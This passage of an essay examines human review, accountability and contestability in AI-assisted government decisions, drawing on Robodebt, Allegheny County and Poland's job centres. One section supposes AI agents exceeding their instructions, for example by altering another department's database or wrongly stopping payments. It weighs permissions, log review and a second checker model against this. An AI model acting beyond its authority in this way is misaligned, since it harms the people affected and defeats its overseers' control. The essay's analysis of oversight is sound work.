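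Part of the difficulty is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. A reviewer may follow wrong advice or overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the bias appears to vary in strength with the task, the interface and the reviewer's accountability.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment that compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with members of the general public on an identification task in which an AI system sometimes gave wrong advice. On the easy items, the model-based estimate of the chance of following wrong advice was 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%). Participants' background in AI and their beliefs about it made no detectable difference. The cadets may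 have done better because of their training or because of the kind of person West Point admits, and the comparison can't separate the two. If the same rates applied to a benefit office whose system made 10,000 wrong decisions, reviewers like the cadets would approve 830 of them and reviewers like the public 1,820. Benefit files are often harder than the experiment's easy items, so the real numbers could be higher.

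Reviewers don't always trust a machine more than a person, though. In two experiments, researchers gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert. But in the second experiment, they were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. With this pattern, which the researchers call selective adherence, a reviewer might correct the machine's errors for one group and not for another. The pattern did not appear in a later version with Dutch civil servants, held soon after the childcare-benefits scandal.

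The best evidence for human review comes from Allegheny County, where a technical fault caused a screening tool to show some wrong scores to the staff who decide which calls to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) reports that the staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. They also had information about the call, which they could compare with the score.

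Poland's job centres had less success. An article from HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, describes how a computer-based interview helped sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. The question about the main obstacle to finding work offered 22 preset answers. The system put 2% of people in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third, where people were less likely to get help. Clerks could change the profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, reported that they did so in fewer than 1% of cases.

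Clerks rarely overrode the profiling tool, which could mean that it was nearly always right, but they evidently left many results in place despite having a low opinion of it. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. A minister who saw only the override rate would have assumed that the clerks agreed with the results.

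Giving reviewers more power also makes it harder for the minister to control which goal the system achieves. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the strategist, who chooses an algorithm for its effects on society, from the reviewer, who makes the final decision in each case. If reviewers can change any recommendation, the strategist has no control over the goal. A cap on changes reduces their influence, but a cap of 5% would still let them alter 50,000 decisions in a million. In an employment service, for example, the minister may want training places to draw more people with care duties into work, while reviewers give the places to whoever looks likely to find a job soonest.

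Tschiatschek and colleagues suggest that the strategist could choose the algorithm that performs best under the worst decisions reviewers might make. They also want reviewers to be told clearly what the strategist's aims are. The minister then has to check her reviewers as well as the automated systems.

### Reviewing a million decisions

Suppose the benefit office makes a million decisions a year and employs 50 reviewers, who each work 1,600 hours. Their combined 80,000 hours allow 4.8 minutes per decision, which is enough time to read a summary and approve or reject it. If a real review takes 40 minutes, because the reviewer opens the original documents and perhaps phones an employer, the team can review 120,000 decisions, or 12%. Reviewing all of them would take about 417 people, roughly as many as the government replaced.

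Spreading 50 reviewers across every decision may be worse than having them review a few properly. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* summarises research which found that time pressure and complex tasks may increase people's reliance on a machine's advice, while having to answer to others reduces it. An office that hurries through every claim can report that a human reviewed all its decisions, and the reviewer may be blamed for mistakes, but the minister learns little about how well the agents work.

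Random sampling needs far fewer people. If one decision in 1,000 contains an error, a random sample of 3,000 decisions has about a 95% chance of including at least one error (1 − 0.999^3,000). Reviewing the sample at 40 minutes per decision takes 2,000 hours, a year's work for one and a quarter people.

The sample is less informative than it may sound. If reviewers miss half of the errors they see, they need about 6,000 cases for the same chance of spotting one. The sample also gives only a rough estimate of the number of errors. Three errors in 3,000 cases are consistent with about 200 to 2,900 errors in the full million, at the 95% confidence level. A fault may also be confined to a small group, such as 500 claimants whose employer uses an unusual payslip. A sample of 3,000 would have only a 78% chance of including one of them, and the reviewer might dismiss that case as a one-off slip.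 The office would do better to take extra samples from refusals, stopped payments and small groups of claimants.

Reviewers can compare a decision only with a standard someone has set. They can measure how often the agents break a seven-day rule, but they can't count breaches of "verify anything suspicious" until someone decides what "suspicious" means. Sampling also can't show that the goal itself is wrong. In the earlier example of two fraud thresholds, the lower one led the office to investigate 13,400 claimants who had no serious overpayment. A reviewer who checked whether each claimant had scored above the threshold would mark all 13,400 decisions as correct.

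Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, calls relying on review at the end of the process an "oversight fallacy". Many troubling outcomes occur when systems work as their designers intended, and a late reviewer sees the effects of the objectives but not how they were chosen. In Santoro's hypothetical example, a city adopts a platform that balances costs, environmental targets and performance across its services. Investment gradually shifts towards neighbourhoods that already do well, yet no single decision looks like an error. Reviewing decisions one at a time would miss the shift. Comparing spending across neighbourhoods could reveal it, but officials would still have to decide whether they wanted that distribution.

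### Agents that exceed their instructions

The sampling arithmetic assumes that errors appear in the decisions under review. An AI agent can also do something nobody asked for, such as altering a record in another department's database to clear an obstacle. A reviewer who looks only at the finished claim may find nothing wrong.

A company that builds a model can test whether it stays within its instructions, repeat the tests, and delay the product if the model fails. A ministry that buys an agent usually knows less about it than the developer does and may depend on the developer to disclose the test results.

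Even with a reassuring test result, the minister wouldn't know how often agents in her own office would exceed their authority, because the developer may never have tested them on benefit claims or with access to the office's systems. The office can limit the damage through permissions, since an agent with no access to another department's database can't alter it. Permissions are less useful against misuse of the access an agent needs for its job. For example, an agent that needs to be able to stop payments could stop them wrongly. If agents exceeded their instructions in only one claim in 10,000, they would still do so 100 times in a million claims. The office therefore needs to review the logs of what its agents did as well as the decisions they reached.

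### Using AI to check AI

Defenders of automation can reply that AI also reduces the work of checking. A second system could decide all million claims again from the original documents and send reviewers only the ones where it disagreed with the first. If they disagreed on 2% of claims, reviewers would have 20,000 cases, which about eight of the 50 reviewers could handle in a year at 40 minutes each. The office could also plant invented claims with known answers among the real ones. This would test the agents, the checking system and the human reviewers together, more thoroughly than most ministers could have tested several hundred caseworkers.

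A second system is a better check if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the first system gets 1,000 claims wrong. A checker that catches 90% of these errors leaves 100. But a checker built on the same language model may misread the same documents in the same way. If it catches only 30%, 700 wrong decisions remain, and they look more reliable because two systems agreed on them. The office should therefore use a different model for the checker, preferably from another supplier, and measure what the checker misses.

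Reviewers can estimate the error rate among the 980,000 claims on which the systems agree by checking a sample. If they recognise every error and find none in 3,000 claims, the minister can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000, which would still allow nearly 1,000 errors across all the agreed claims.

The checker also needs to see the evidence the first system left out. Niu proposes that systems record the material they excluded as well as the material they used. For a benefit claim, the record would list the documents an agent retrieved but ignored and the passages it cut for length, with a standard reason for each. An auditor could then check whether agents regularly leave out letters from landlords, for instance. The record wouldn't include a payslip that never reached the file, so reviewers would sometimes still have to contact the claimant.

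Niu's other proposals deliberately slow decisions down. Before approving a high-stakes draft, an official would have to ask for more evidence, inspect the sources or write down a reason. Each draft would come with a counter-argument, and the office would record how it settled the disagreement. The people who decide whether a system is safe to release would be independent of those responsible for improving its scores. These measures take time and money, which the government hoped to save by automating. But the office may need them only for decisions that can seriously harm someone, such as stopping a family's income, and could still pay straightforward claims at once.

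Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review that case through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. Under this rule, the benefit office would first have to test its 50 reviewers on files with known errors, at the speed it expected them to work. If they caught few of the errors, the minister couldn't cite their presence as proof that she was in control.

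Ministers also need a reason to look for bad news. The UAE's plan to assess ministers partly on how fast they adopt AI gives them a reason to avoid checks that would slow adoption.

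## Who answers for a goal

A minister is more likely to look for bad news if somebody can make her explain it. The third premise, that someone answers for the goals, depends on this outside pressure.

### The parts of accountability

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is the person or organisation whose conduct is at issue. The forum is whoever the actor must answer to, such as a parliament, a court, an auditor or a superior. The actor must explain and justify the conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

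Those consequences range from a fine or dismissal to a ruined reputation, and they need not come from the forum itself. An ombudsman, who investigates how public bodies treat people, can often only recommend a remedy and leave parliament to press the minister. But some consequence has to be possible, because otherwise, Bovens argues, the actor is only supplying information.

If the minister publishes the office's fraud threshold online, she makes the office more transparent, but that doesn't require anyone to read it or give anyone the power to make her defend it. Control also differs from accountability, because she can control the AI agents by changing their instructions without anyone having to justify the change. She is morally responsible if she deserves blame, even if no forum ever questions her. Legal liability is a duty to pay compensation or accept a penalty, and a government can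 meet it by settling a lawsuit with public money while the person who chose the policy stays silent.

Officials usually answer to several forums at once, and each applies its own standard. A court asks whether a minister acted lawfully, and an auditor may ask whether she spent the money well. She could satisfy both while pursuing a goal that most voters would reject. Judging whether she chose the right goal falls mainly to what Bovens calls political forums, which include elected representatives, parties, voters and the media.

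### How responsibility gets lost

The American political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. In the benefit office, an analyst might propose the fraud threshold, a lawyer clear it, a finance official count on the savings and the minister sign a one-page summary. Each of them could truthfully say that the others might have stopped it. The problem affects setting goals at least as much as carrying them out, because policies pass through many committees and the people who write them often leave before the results appear.

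Bovens describes four ways for a forum to respond. It can hold the whole organisation to account, but taxpayers would pay any fine on the benefit office. It can hold the person at the top to account, but that person may never have seen the threshold. It can hold every member to account, which is unfair to a clerk who only processed the data. Or it can judge each person by what they contributed. Bovens considers this last option the most morally adequate, but it requires detailed evidence of who did what, and the organisation under investigation usually holds that evidence.

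In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that we normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they can predict and control what it does. A machine that keeps learning may behave in ways that neither could have foreseen, so it seems unfair to blame them. This is a problem with how the machine carries out its goal. Perhaps nobody could have predicted the seven-day deadline that an AI agent set in the benefit office, but people chose the agent's direction when they gave it the power to close claims and decided that clearing the backlog mattered more than tracing missing payslips.

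The philosopher Deborah Johnson objected in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that the technology doesn't make such a gap inevitable. Whether one appears depends on how people design the system and assign responsibility. A ministry could refuse to switch on any agent until a named official had agreed to answer for everything it did, including what nobody expected. If no official is answerable when harm occurs, it is because the ministry didn't appoint one. Matthias's argument still counts against blaming the official for an unforeseeable error. But accountability in Bovens's sense starts with a duty to explain, and an official can explain why she released an unpredictable system even if she couldn't have predicted what it would do.

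Her post would be unfair, though, if she had no power to stop the system. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared people in that position to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argued that a human operator with little control over an automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation. The benefit office's 50 reviewers are at high risk of being blamed in this way. If one of them approves a wrongful refusal after 4.8 minutes with the file, an inquiry might find that the reviewer should have opened the payslips. That finding about execution would draw attention away from whoever decided that 50 reviewers were enough for a million decisions.

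### Robodebt's arithmetic

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that little of this depends on sophisticated technology. From 2015 to 2019, the Department of Human Services used it to look for welfare recipients who had earned more than they reported and to recover the supposed overpayments. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes a simple method. The department obtained a figure for a person's annual employment income from the tax office, divided it by 26 to get a fortnightly average, and compared that average with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to prove that their report was correct, and demanded money back if they failed to do so.

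A hypothetical student has no job for 13 fortnights, claims benefits and truthfully reports earning nothing. She then works for 13 fortnights, earning $1,600 a fortnight, and claims no benefits. Her income for the year is $20,800, an average of $800 a fortnight. Under a simplified, invented benefit rule, she can receive $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100.

| | Her real earnings | Averaged earnings |
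|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight on benefits | $0 | $800 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $500 | $150 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | $6,500 | $1,950 |
| Benefit paid | $6,500 | $6,500 |
| Debt | $0 | $4,550 |

Someone who earned $800 every fortnight and hid it while claiming for 13 fortnights would really owe $4,550. The tax office would hold the same annual figure for that person as for the student, so no calculation based on it could distinguish them. Peter Whiteford, who examined the method for a later public inquiry, wrote in The Conversation that the method effectively assumed steady earnings all year. That assumption was especially poor for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

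The software divided by 26 correctly, so a more advanced system with the same instruction would have produced the same false debt. To avoid the error, the department needed evidence of what people had earned in each fortnight. It left recipients to find that evidence, though the scheme reached back to the 2010–11 tax year and some would have needed payslips several years old.

### How the scheme got past its forums

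The scheme began as a way to save money. The government expected the welfare package that contained it to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through income matching. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), later examined how the scheme came about. In a passage reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, the inquiry expressed dismay at how far public servants would go "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings".

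Officials had known of a legal problem from the start. In 2014 the Department of Social Services, responsible for welfare policy, had advice that using averages to calculate entitlement might be inconsistent with the law, and it maintained that the scheme needed new legislation. In February 2015 the social services minister, Scott Morrison, authorised Human Services to develop the proposal further. A month later it went to the Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee as part of one of 51 social-services budget proposals, and the committee approved it.

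The committee's papers mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. The Royal Commission found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, knew about both and was central to drafting the proposal. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that he had intentionally misled officials at Social Services while the two departments prepared it. The omission also kept the question from parliament, because Cabinet had no reason to ask for a new law without knowing that the policy needed one.

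By the end of 2016 the scheme faced public criticism for inaccurate debts, and some critics suggested that it was unlawful. Human Services paused it in January 2017, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an investigation. The Royal Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, did not tell the Ombudsman's staff about the 2014 advice when she met them that month. Her department later handed over the advice, together with new, more favourable advice and a false explanation that the scheme had changed since 2014. The anti-corruption commission found that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme met legal and policy requirements, and the scheme resumed.

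Individual recipients won cases, but the scheme carried on. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* refers to numerous tribunal decisions that struck down the use of averaging. In 2018 the head of Human Services raised doubts about the scheme's lawfulness with the department's chief lawyer. The scheme ended only after the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, found in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging broke social security law. There was also a case in the Federal Court that year.

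Ministers also had chances to ask whether the method was sound. AAP's *Ministers taken to task for unlawful robodebt scheme* reports that the Royal Commission found Alan Tudge knew by January 2017 that the scheme was issuing inaccurate debt notices. He made several improvements but was not open to changing its fundamental features. Tudge strongly rejected what the inquiry wrote about his use of the media. The inquiry also found that the scheme would probably have ended if Christian Porter, another minister, had promptly asked for legal advice in early 2017. Porter replied that he had acted in good faith on the advice he received.

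The scheme pursued 433,000 people for A$1.7 billion, according to Ramos and Stojmenova Duh. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly took more than $750 million from 381,000 of them. One of them, Felicity de Somerville, lost $11,500 from her bank account without warning in 2017, according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026). The Royal Commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

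### Consequences for named people

In its July 2023 report, the Royal Commission concluded that Robodebt had been "neither fair nor legal" and, in a sealed chapter, referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. That body at first declined to investigate because it was unlikely to find significant new evidence and could not itself impose a sanction, according to IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals*.

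The anti-corruption commissioner, Paul Brereton, was connected through the military reserve to one of the six, the former Human Services head Kathryn Campbell. An official inspector found that he committed misconduct by taking part in the refusal, according to Head Topics' *Paul Brereton’s Combative Defence Amid Ongoing NACC Investigation*. Brereton denied that his handling of conflicts of interest was inadequate, and announced that he would step down in July 2026. A deputy commissioner had begun a new investigation in April 2025.

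In findings published on 11 March 2026, more than a decade after the Cabinet committee approved the scheme, she found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four, including Morrison and Campbell, had not. She did not refer either of the two to prosecutors, because their key admissions to her investigation were not admissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak. She had also heard the witnesses in private. Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* criticised this on the ground that public hearings in New South Wales had not prevented later convictions.

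Some officials answered to a different body, the Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees the conduct of public servants. In 2024 it found that 12 current and former officials had breached their code of conduct. It named Campbell and Renée Leon, who had succeeded her at Human Services. Both had already left the public service, so they could no longer be demoted or dismissed.

The two inquiries disagreed most about Morrison, who had approved the proposal's development and later became prime minister. According to the sealed chapter, quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2026), he "failed to meet his ministerial responsibility" to ensure that Cabinet was properly informed and that the scheme was lawful. The anti-corruption investigation did not accept that he should have realised the proposal was misleading. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*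 reports that the investigation attributed his failure to realise this to shortcomings in the departments. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, welcomed the finding as clearing him of misleading Cabinet.

The disagreement partly reflects two of Bovens's approaches. The Royal Commission applied the traditional rule that a minister answers for what his department puts forward, while the anti-corruption investigation judged each person by what they knew and did. The individual approach is fairer to a minister whose officials deceived him, but it leaves a gap in accountability for the policy's direction. Two officials had to answer for hiding the legal problem, but no minister faced a formal sanction for choosing to pursue savings through a method that made recipients disprove their debts.

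Legal liability was easier to establish. In 2020 the government reached a settlement with Robodebt's victims, which The New Daily reported was worth $1.2 billion. The government paid with public money, and the settlement didn't require any minister to justify the goal. Voters removed the government in 2022, and its successor set up the Royal Commission, but voters weigh so many issues in an election that nobody can say how much Robodebt contributed to the result.

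### The incentive to stay opaque

Concealment kept the scheme going for years, and the officials involved had something to gain from it. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, treat those who design and run decision systems as agents of the public whose interests may differ from the public's. These agents often justify secrecy by saying that applicants will cheat or that competitors will steal a valuable design. Cofone and Strandburg accept that both risks can be real, but warn that people can use the same arguments to hide bias, inefficiency or a choice that suits the people who made it. They therefore don't want to leave decisions about disclosure to those who design and run the systems.

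One proposal is to start with an error profile, which shows how often a system makes each kind of mistake and how the mistakes fall on different groups. Agencies can publish this without helping anyone cheat. If the errors mostly run in one direction or hit one group much harder, a regulator would presume that the agency must disclose more, and the agency would have to argue otherwise. For Robodebt, the government could have published how many debts shrank or disappeared once people produced their payslips. That count would have missed people who paid false debts because they couldn't find the evidence, so an accurate profile would also have needed a random sample of debts checked against employers' records.

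An error profile, like sampling benefit decisions, can't show that the goal itself is wrong. Someone still has to defend the choice to recover small debts from poor people.

### Four questions to ask of any goal

Robodebt suggests a test for the third premise. Each goal should have a named office that answers for it, a record of the choice, a forum that can reverse the choice, and a consequence for the office-holder if the choice proves indefensible. Robodebt had ministers and departments in charge, many records and several forums. But the document that reached the Cabinet committee left out the scheme's method, and the Ombudsman judged the scheme on a false account of it.

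Several of the Royal Commission's recommendations would make the test easier to pass. Every new policy proposal would state whether it needs a change in the law and include any legal advice on that question. Departments would document the assumptions behind promised savings and publish the rules and algorithms of automated systems so independent experts could examine them. Officials would have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman, and former agency heads could still face disciplinary findings after leaving. A new or existing body would audit automated decisions.

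The government accepted these recommendations at least in principle. Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek count 56 recommendations in *Statement on the NACC’s Operation Myrtleford report*, but the Royal Commission lists 57. The government's count omits the last one, which would end the special exemption that keeps Cabinet documents out of freedom-of-information requests. The omission matters because a national government's choices of direction are most likely to be recorded in Cabinet papers.

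Progress on automated decisions has been slow too. In November 2026 the Centre for Public Integrity, an Australian research group, warned that the government risked repeating Robodebt. Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* reports that almost two years after a public consultation ended, the government had still not said when it would publish draft legislation. The group's main example was a tool that sets the level of home care for older people. It often underestimates what they need. Assessment staff are not allowed to correct the result but have to face the disappointed families, which puts them in much the same position as the operators Elish described.

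The last part of the test can work against the others. An official who expects punishment has a reason to keep doubts off the record, or to mislead an investigator as Wilson did. The record should therefore be made before the outcome is known, and someone outside the department should hold a copy. Punishing concealment more severely than an honest mistake also helps.

The UAE's plan meets only part of this standard. Ministers answer to the prime minister for how quickly they adopt AI agents, and a superior can be a forum in Bovens's sense. But the assessment doesn't make anyone answer for setting the target at 50%.

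In the imagined benefit office, the engineer's instruction "when in doubt, hold the payment" would pass the test only if the minister adopted it as her own policy and recorded how many eligible families she expected it to leave without money. A legislative committee could then question her about the number and, if her reasons were poor, press her to remove the instruction and resign. If only the engineer's name is on the instruction, the engineer will probably take the blame for a choice about whom the office should protect.

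## Contesting a decision, a rule or a goal

A legislative committee can question the minister about an instruction to hold doubtful payments, but the families waiting for their money are not on the committee. The fourth premise, that people affected can get the goals changed, therefore depends on contestability. Contestability means that people affected by a programme can challenge a decision, a rule or a goal before someone with the power to change it, though the challenge need not succeed.

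Suppose the imagined benefit office supports people who earn less than $1,500 a month. A cleaner earned $2,400 a month for eight months and didn't claim support. Her employer then cut her hours, and for the last four months she has earned $600 a month and claimed support. The office averages each claimant's income over the year. One of its AI agents misreads a $600 payslip as $6,000, calculates an average of $2,250 a month and stops her payments.

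The cleaner first challenges the decision, arguing that the agent misread her income. An official corrects the figure, but her average is still $1,800, so she gets nothing. She and other claimants then challenge the rule and argue that the office shouldn't average income at all. The office agrees to look at each month separately, and her payments resume. But the minister still ranks recovering money above paying people correctly, so the office soon adopts another rule that serves the same ranking. It now holds a payment until the claimant produces payslips for the whole past year. The cleaner has lost two of hers, so her money stops again. To prevent this, she would have to challenge the goal and argue that recovering money shouldn't outrank paying people correctly.

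Successfully challenging the goal wouldn't correct past decisions either. If the minister puts accuracy first from tomorrow, the office will still owe the cleaner for the weeks when it wrongly paid her nothing, and she will get that money only if somebody reopens her file.

### Explanation, recourse, oversight and participation

The office might explain its decision by telling the cleaner that her average income was $1,800. She needs to know this to dispute the averaging, but the explanation doesn't give her anyone to dispute it with.

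Recourse means changing one's own situation to get a better result. The office could truthfully tell the cleaner that she would qualify if her average income fell by a little over $300 a month. Following that advice would mean adapting to the averaging, not contesting it. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) argues that recourse and contestability tend to need different facts. Useful advice concerns things people can change, such as work experience, while a challenge may depend on things they can't, such as race or age. To rule out discrimination, the cleaner might need to know what the system would have decided if she had been white, or a man, or a white man. Two characteristics give three combinations to test, and ten give 1,023 (2^10 − 1). Huang and Grote suggest letting people ask the model a limited number of such questions themselves.

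Human oversight can also leave out the person affected. One of the office's 50 reviewers might correct the cleaner's file, or approve the mistake, without ever speaking to her. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) reports an argument by the scholar Sarra that a human in the loop is not enough unless that human and the person affected can exchange arguments about the case.

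Participation gives people a say, but usually on questions the organiser has chosen. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) cites interview research which found that companies developing AI tend to hold quick consultations on narrow points and seldom ask the public what problem to solve. By contrast, people who contest a system make an explicit demand of those responsible for it, whether or not anyone asked for their opinion.

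### A broad definition and two narrow ones

Researchers disagree about how broadly to define "contestability". Alfrink and colleagues call an AI system contestable if it is open and responsive to human intervention throughout its life, including during its design. The cleaner could then object to averaging before the office used it. But some of the features the researchers recommend mainly serve the staff who run a system, so an office could adopt those features and still ignore claimants. Because their definition is about AI systems, it may also not cover a goal that the minister set before anyone commissioned the software.

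Huang and Grote deliberately define contestability more narrowly, as the provision of information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. They treat whether an institution should use a model at all as a separate question, which they call justification. Experts have to show that the model is reliable, and the institution has to show that its use is fair and legitimate. The separation makes sense because a person disputing one refusal needs different information from a public judging a whole system. But it gives the cleaner only a right to hear why averaging is justified, without any way to reject the answer.

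*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) gives the second narrow definition, which is more formal. In the benefit office example, the office can't observe whether a claim contains a serious overpayment, so it estimates the probability and investigates if the estimate is above a threshold. Under this definition, a claimant can contest the investigation if her claim contains no serious overpayment, or if a correct estimate from correct data would have been at or below the threshold. She has good evidence if equally well-supported models give different results for her, if the office holds wrong information, or if it overlooked a fact that would change the result.

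Freiesleben and his co-authors accept that people may also object to the threshold or to the principles behind it, but they set those objections aside. In the earlier example, the lower fraud threshold wrongly flagged 13,400 claimants. All of them could contest their investigations and win, and the office could still leave τ where it was and investigate a similar number the following year.

### The republican argument

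The case for letting people challenge more than errors comes largely from republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy that treats freedom as not being subject to anyone's arbitrary power. Its best-known modern defender is the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit.

1. A person is unfree if someone else can interfere in her life at will, even if that person never does so.
2. Governments have to interfere in people's lives, for example by taxing them or setting conditions for benefits.
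3. This leaves people free only if the government can't impose whatever it likes regardless of what they want and think.
4. Elections give people part of the control they need, but not all of it.
5. People must therefore also be able to contest effectively what the government does.

The first step is the most disputed. Pettit's standard example is a slave whose kind master never hurts him but could do so at any moment. Someone who thinks freedom requires only the absence of interference will say this slave is free while the kindness lasts. On Pettit's view, claimants at a benefit office that always paid correctly would be in a similar position if the minister could change its goals tomorrow and nobody could object. A reader who rejects the example might still accept the conclusion, because officials whom nobody can challenge are less likely to discover their mistakes.

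Under the third step, a challenge can be effective even if it fails. *Democracy what why how* (2025), a lecture handout on the republican view, says that people who dislike a law should be able to see it as a fair compromise, reached through procedures they can use on equal terms with others. But a complaints process doesn't meet this step if the minister chooses which complaints to hear, because claimants would again depend on her goodwill.

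Elections are a poor way to change a single goal, though ministers often object to the fourth step by saying that voters can already change the goals by changing the government. Elections give everyone an equal vote and can remove a whole government at once, which no appeal can do. But in a country with two million voters, the 13,400 wrongly investigated claimants would make up less than 0.7% of the electorate.

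An election can even reward the wrong goal. *Depoliticizing Democracy* (2004) warns that electoral interests can give power to popular passion instead of the common good. A minister, for example, may win more votes by looking tough on fraud than by paying people accurately. As a remedy, *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain* (Pettit, 2004) proposes a democracy with two dimensions, one electoral and one "contestatory". Pettit observes that few people would call a country democratic if its courts weren't independent, however fair its elections were.

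Contesting government decisions is an old idea. Pettit (2024) describes how citizens of the Roman republic elected their officials, ran the courts without the officials' direct control, appealed to tribunes or popular assemblies against abuse, and protested in the forum, often riotously. Several people held each office, so citizens could get one official to act against another. Pettit (2009) wants citizens of modern states to check the government not only at elections but also between them, individually and in small groups.

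### Reasons the public can use

People can't contest a goal if they only know why a system decided their own case. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, lists five things a government could justify:

- the decision in an individual case
- the rule or algorithm behind it
- the choice of what the system optimises
- how, and how well, its developers trained it to do that
- its effects on society, including who gains and who loses

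Most technical work on explaining AI focuses on the first two. Pamuk wants officials to defend the other three publicly, in terms ordinary people can judge.

One of Pamuk's examples is a policy that the US State Department announced in March 2025, under which an AI tool searches foreign students' social media for signs of support for terrorist groups. According to news reports, 1,400 visas were revoked in the first month and a half. The department could tell a student that she would have kept her visa if she had deleted certain phrases. Other students would then avoid those phrases, which would give the government more influence over what they say. But nobody would learn how the department defines support for terrorism, or how it weighs a wrongly revoked visa against a missed sympathiser, and those are the choices that the public would need to dispute.

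Publishing technical details doesn't solve this on its own. Pamuk praises Allegheny County for its openness about its child-welfare screening tool, but argues that the result was a dispute among researchers. County officials never defended their goals and trade-offs in a forum that reached the families most affected. Pamuk accepts that public justification guarantees nothing without a critical audience and some way to sanction officials. Public justification also can't replace giving people reasons for the decisions in their own cases, because a public debate about averaging wouldn't reveal that an agent had misread the cleaner's payslip.

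Officials defending a system usually say that it serves the public interest. Cohen and Suzor argue that people must be able to contest that claim too, because the phrase has no settled meaning. The minister can say that recovering money protects taxpayers, and the cleaner can reply that the public has an interest in a welfare system that pays what the law promises. Both appeal to the public interest, so the outcome depends heavily on who decides between them.

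Cohen and Suzor identify three requirements for contesting such claims: people must be able to organise, power must be divided among bodies that can check one another, and challengers must have information from independent sources. They wrote about private AI companies but took these requirements from theories of democratic government, so they also apply to a ministry. Being able to organise is especially important for challenging rules and goals. The cleaner sees only one stopped payment, while a claimants' association that hears from 500 people can see that averaging is the common cause. Yet most appeal procedures for automated decisions deal with complaints one at a time.

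### Whether constant challenge blocks government

Governments also need to be able to put decisions into effect. If anyone could suspend a rule by objecting to it, a taxpayers' group could hold up an increase in the earnings limit while poor families waited for the money. Cohen and Suzor accept that dividing power slows decisions. They don't think every decision should be open to challenge by the same people or to the same degree, and they would use objective criteria to exclude people acting in bad faith.

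Asking for different amounts of evidence at different stages can limit the delay. Huang and Grote distinguish between enough evidence to trigger a review and enough to overturn a decision. The office could open a review when a claimants' group shows that averaging has produced several false results, but keep the rule in force for most people until the group proves that the rule fails generally.

Handling challenges would also take only a small share of the office's staff time. If claimants challenged 1% of its million decisions a year and each challenge took 40 minutes, about four of the 50 reviewers could handle them all. Challenging a rule can save time. Hearing 13,400 separate complaints about the fraud threshold would take nearly 9,000 hours, whereas one inquiry into the threshold could deal with the cause.

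Well-organised people find it easier to contest decisions, rules and goals. Boston's parents defeated a school timetable within weeks, and some of them were defending an advantage. Cohen and Suzor cite research on online platforms for public participation in Madrid and Taiwan, where networks of well-connected citizens learned to exploit the rules. A government that only opens a channel for challenges may therefore hear mostly from people who already have influence. To hear from others, it would have to pay for them to get advice and representation.

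### England's school grades in 2020

In 2020 the government cancelled A-levels, the exams that decide most university places in England, because of the Covid-19 pandemic. The exams regulator, Ofqual, instead calculated grades with an algorithm that, according to Pamuk, used each school's past results and a ranking of its students derived from their teachers' predictions. The government wanted to limit grade inflation and keep the distribution of grades close to earlier years'. Almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools had their grades reduced the most.

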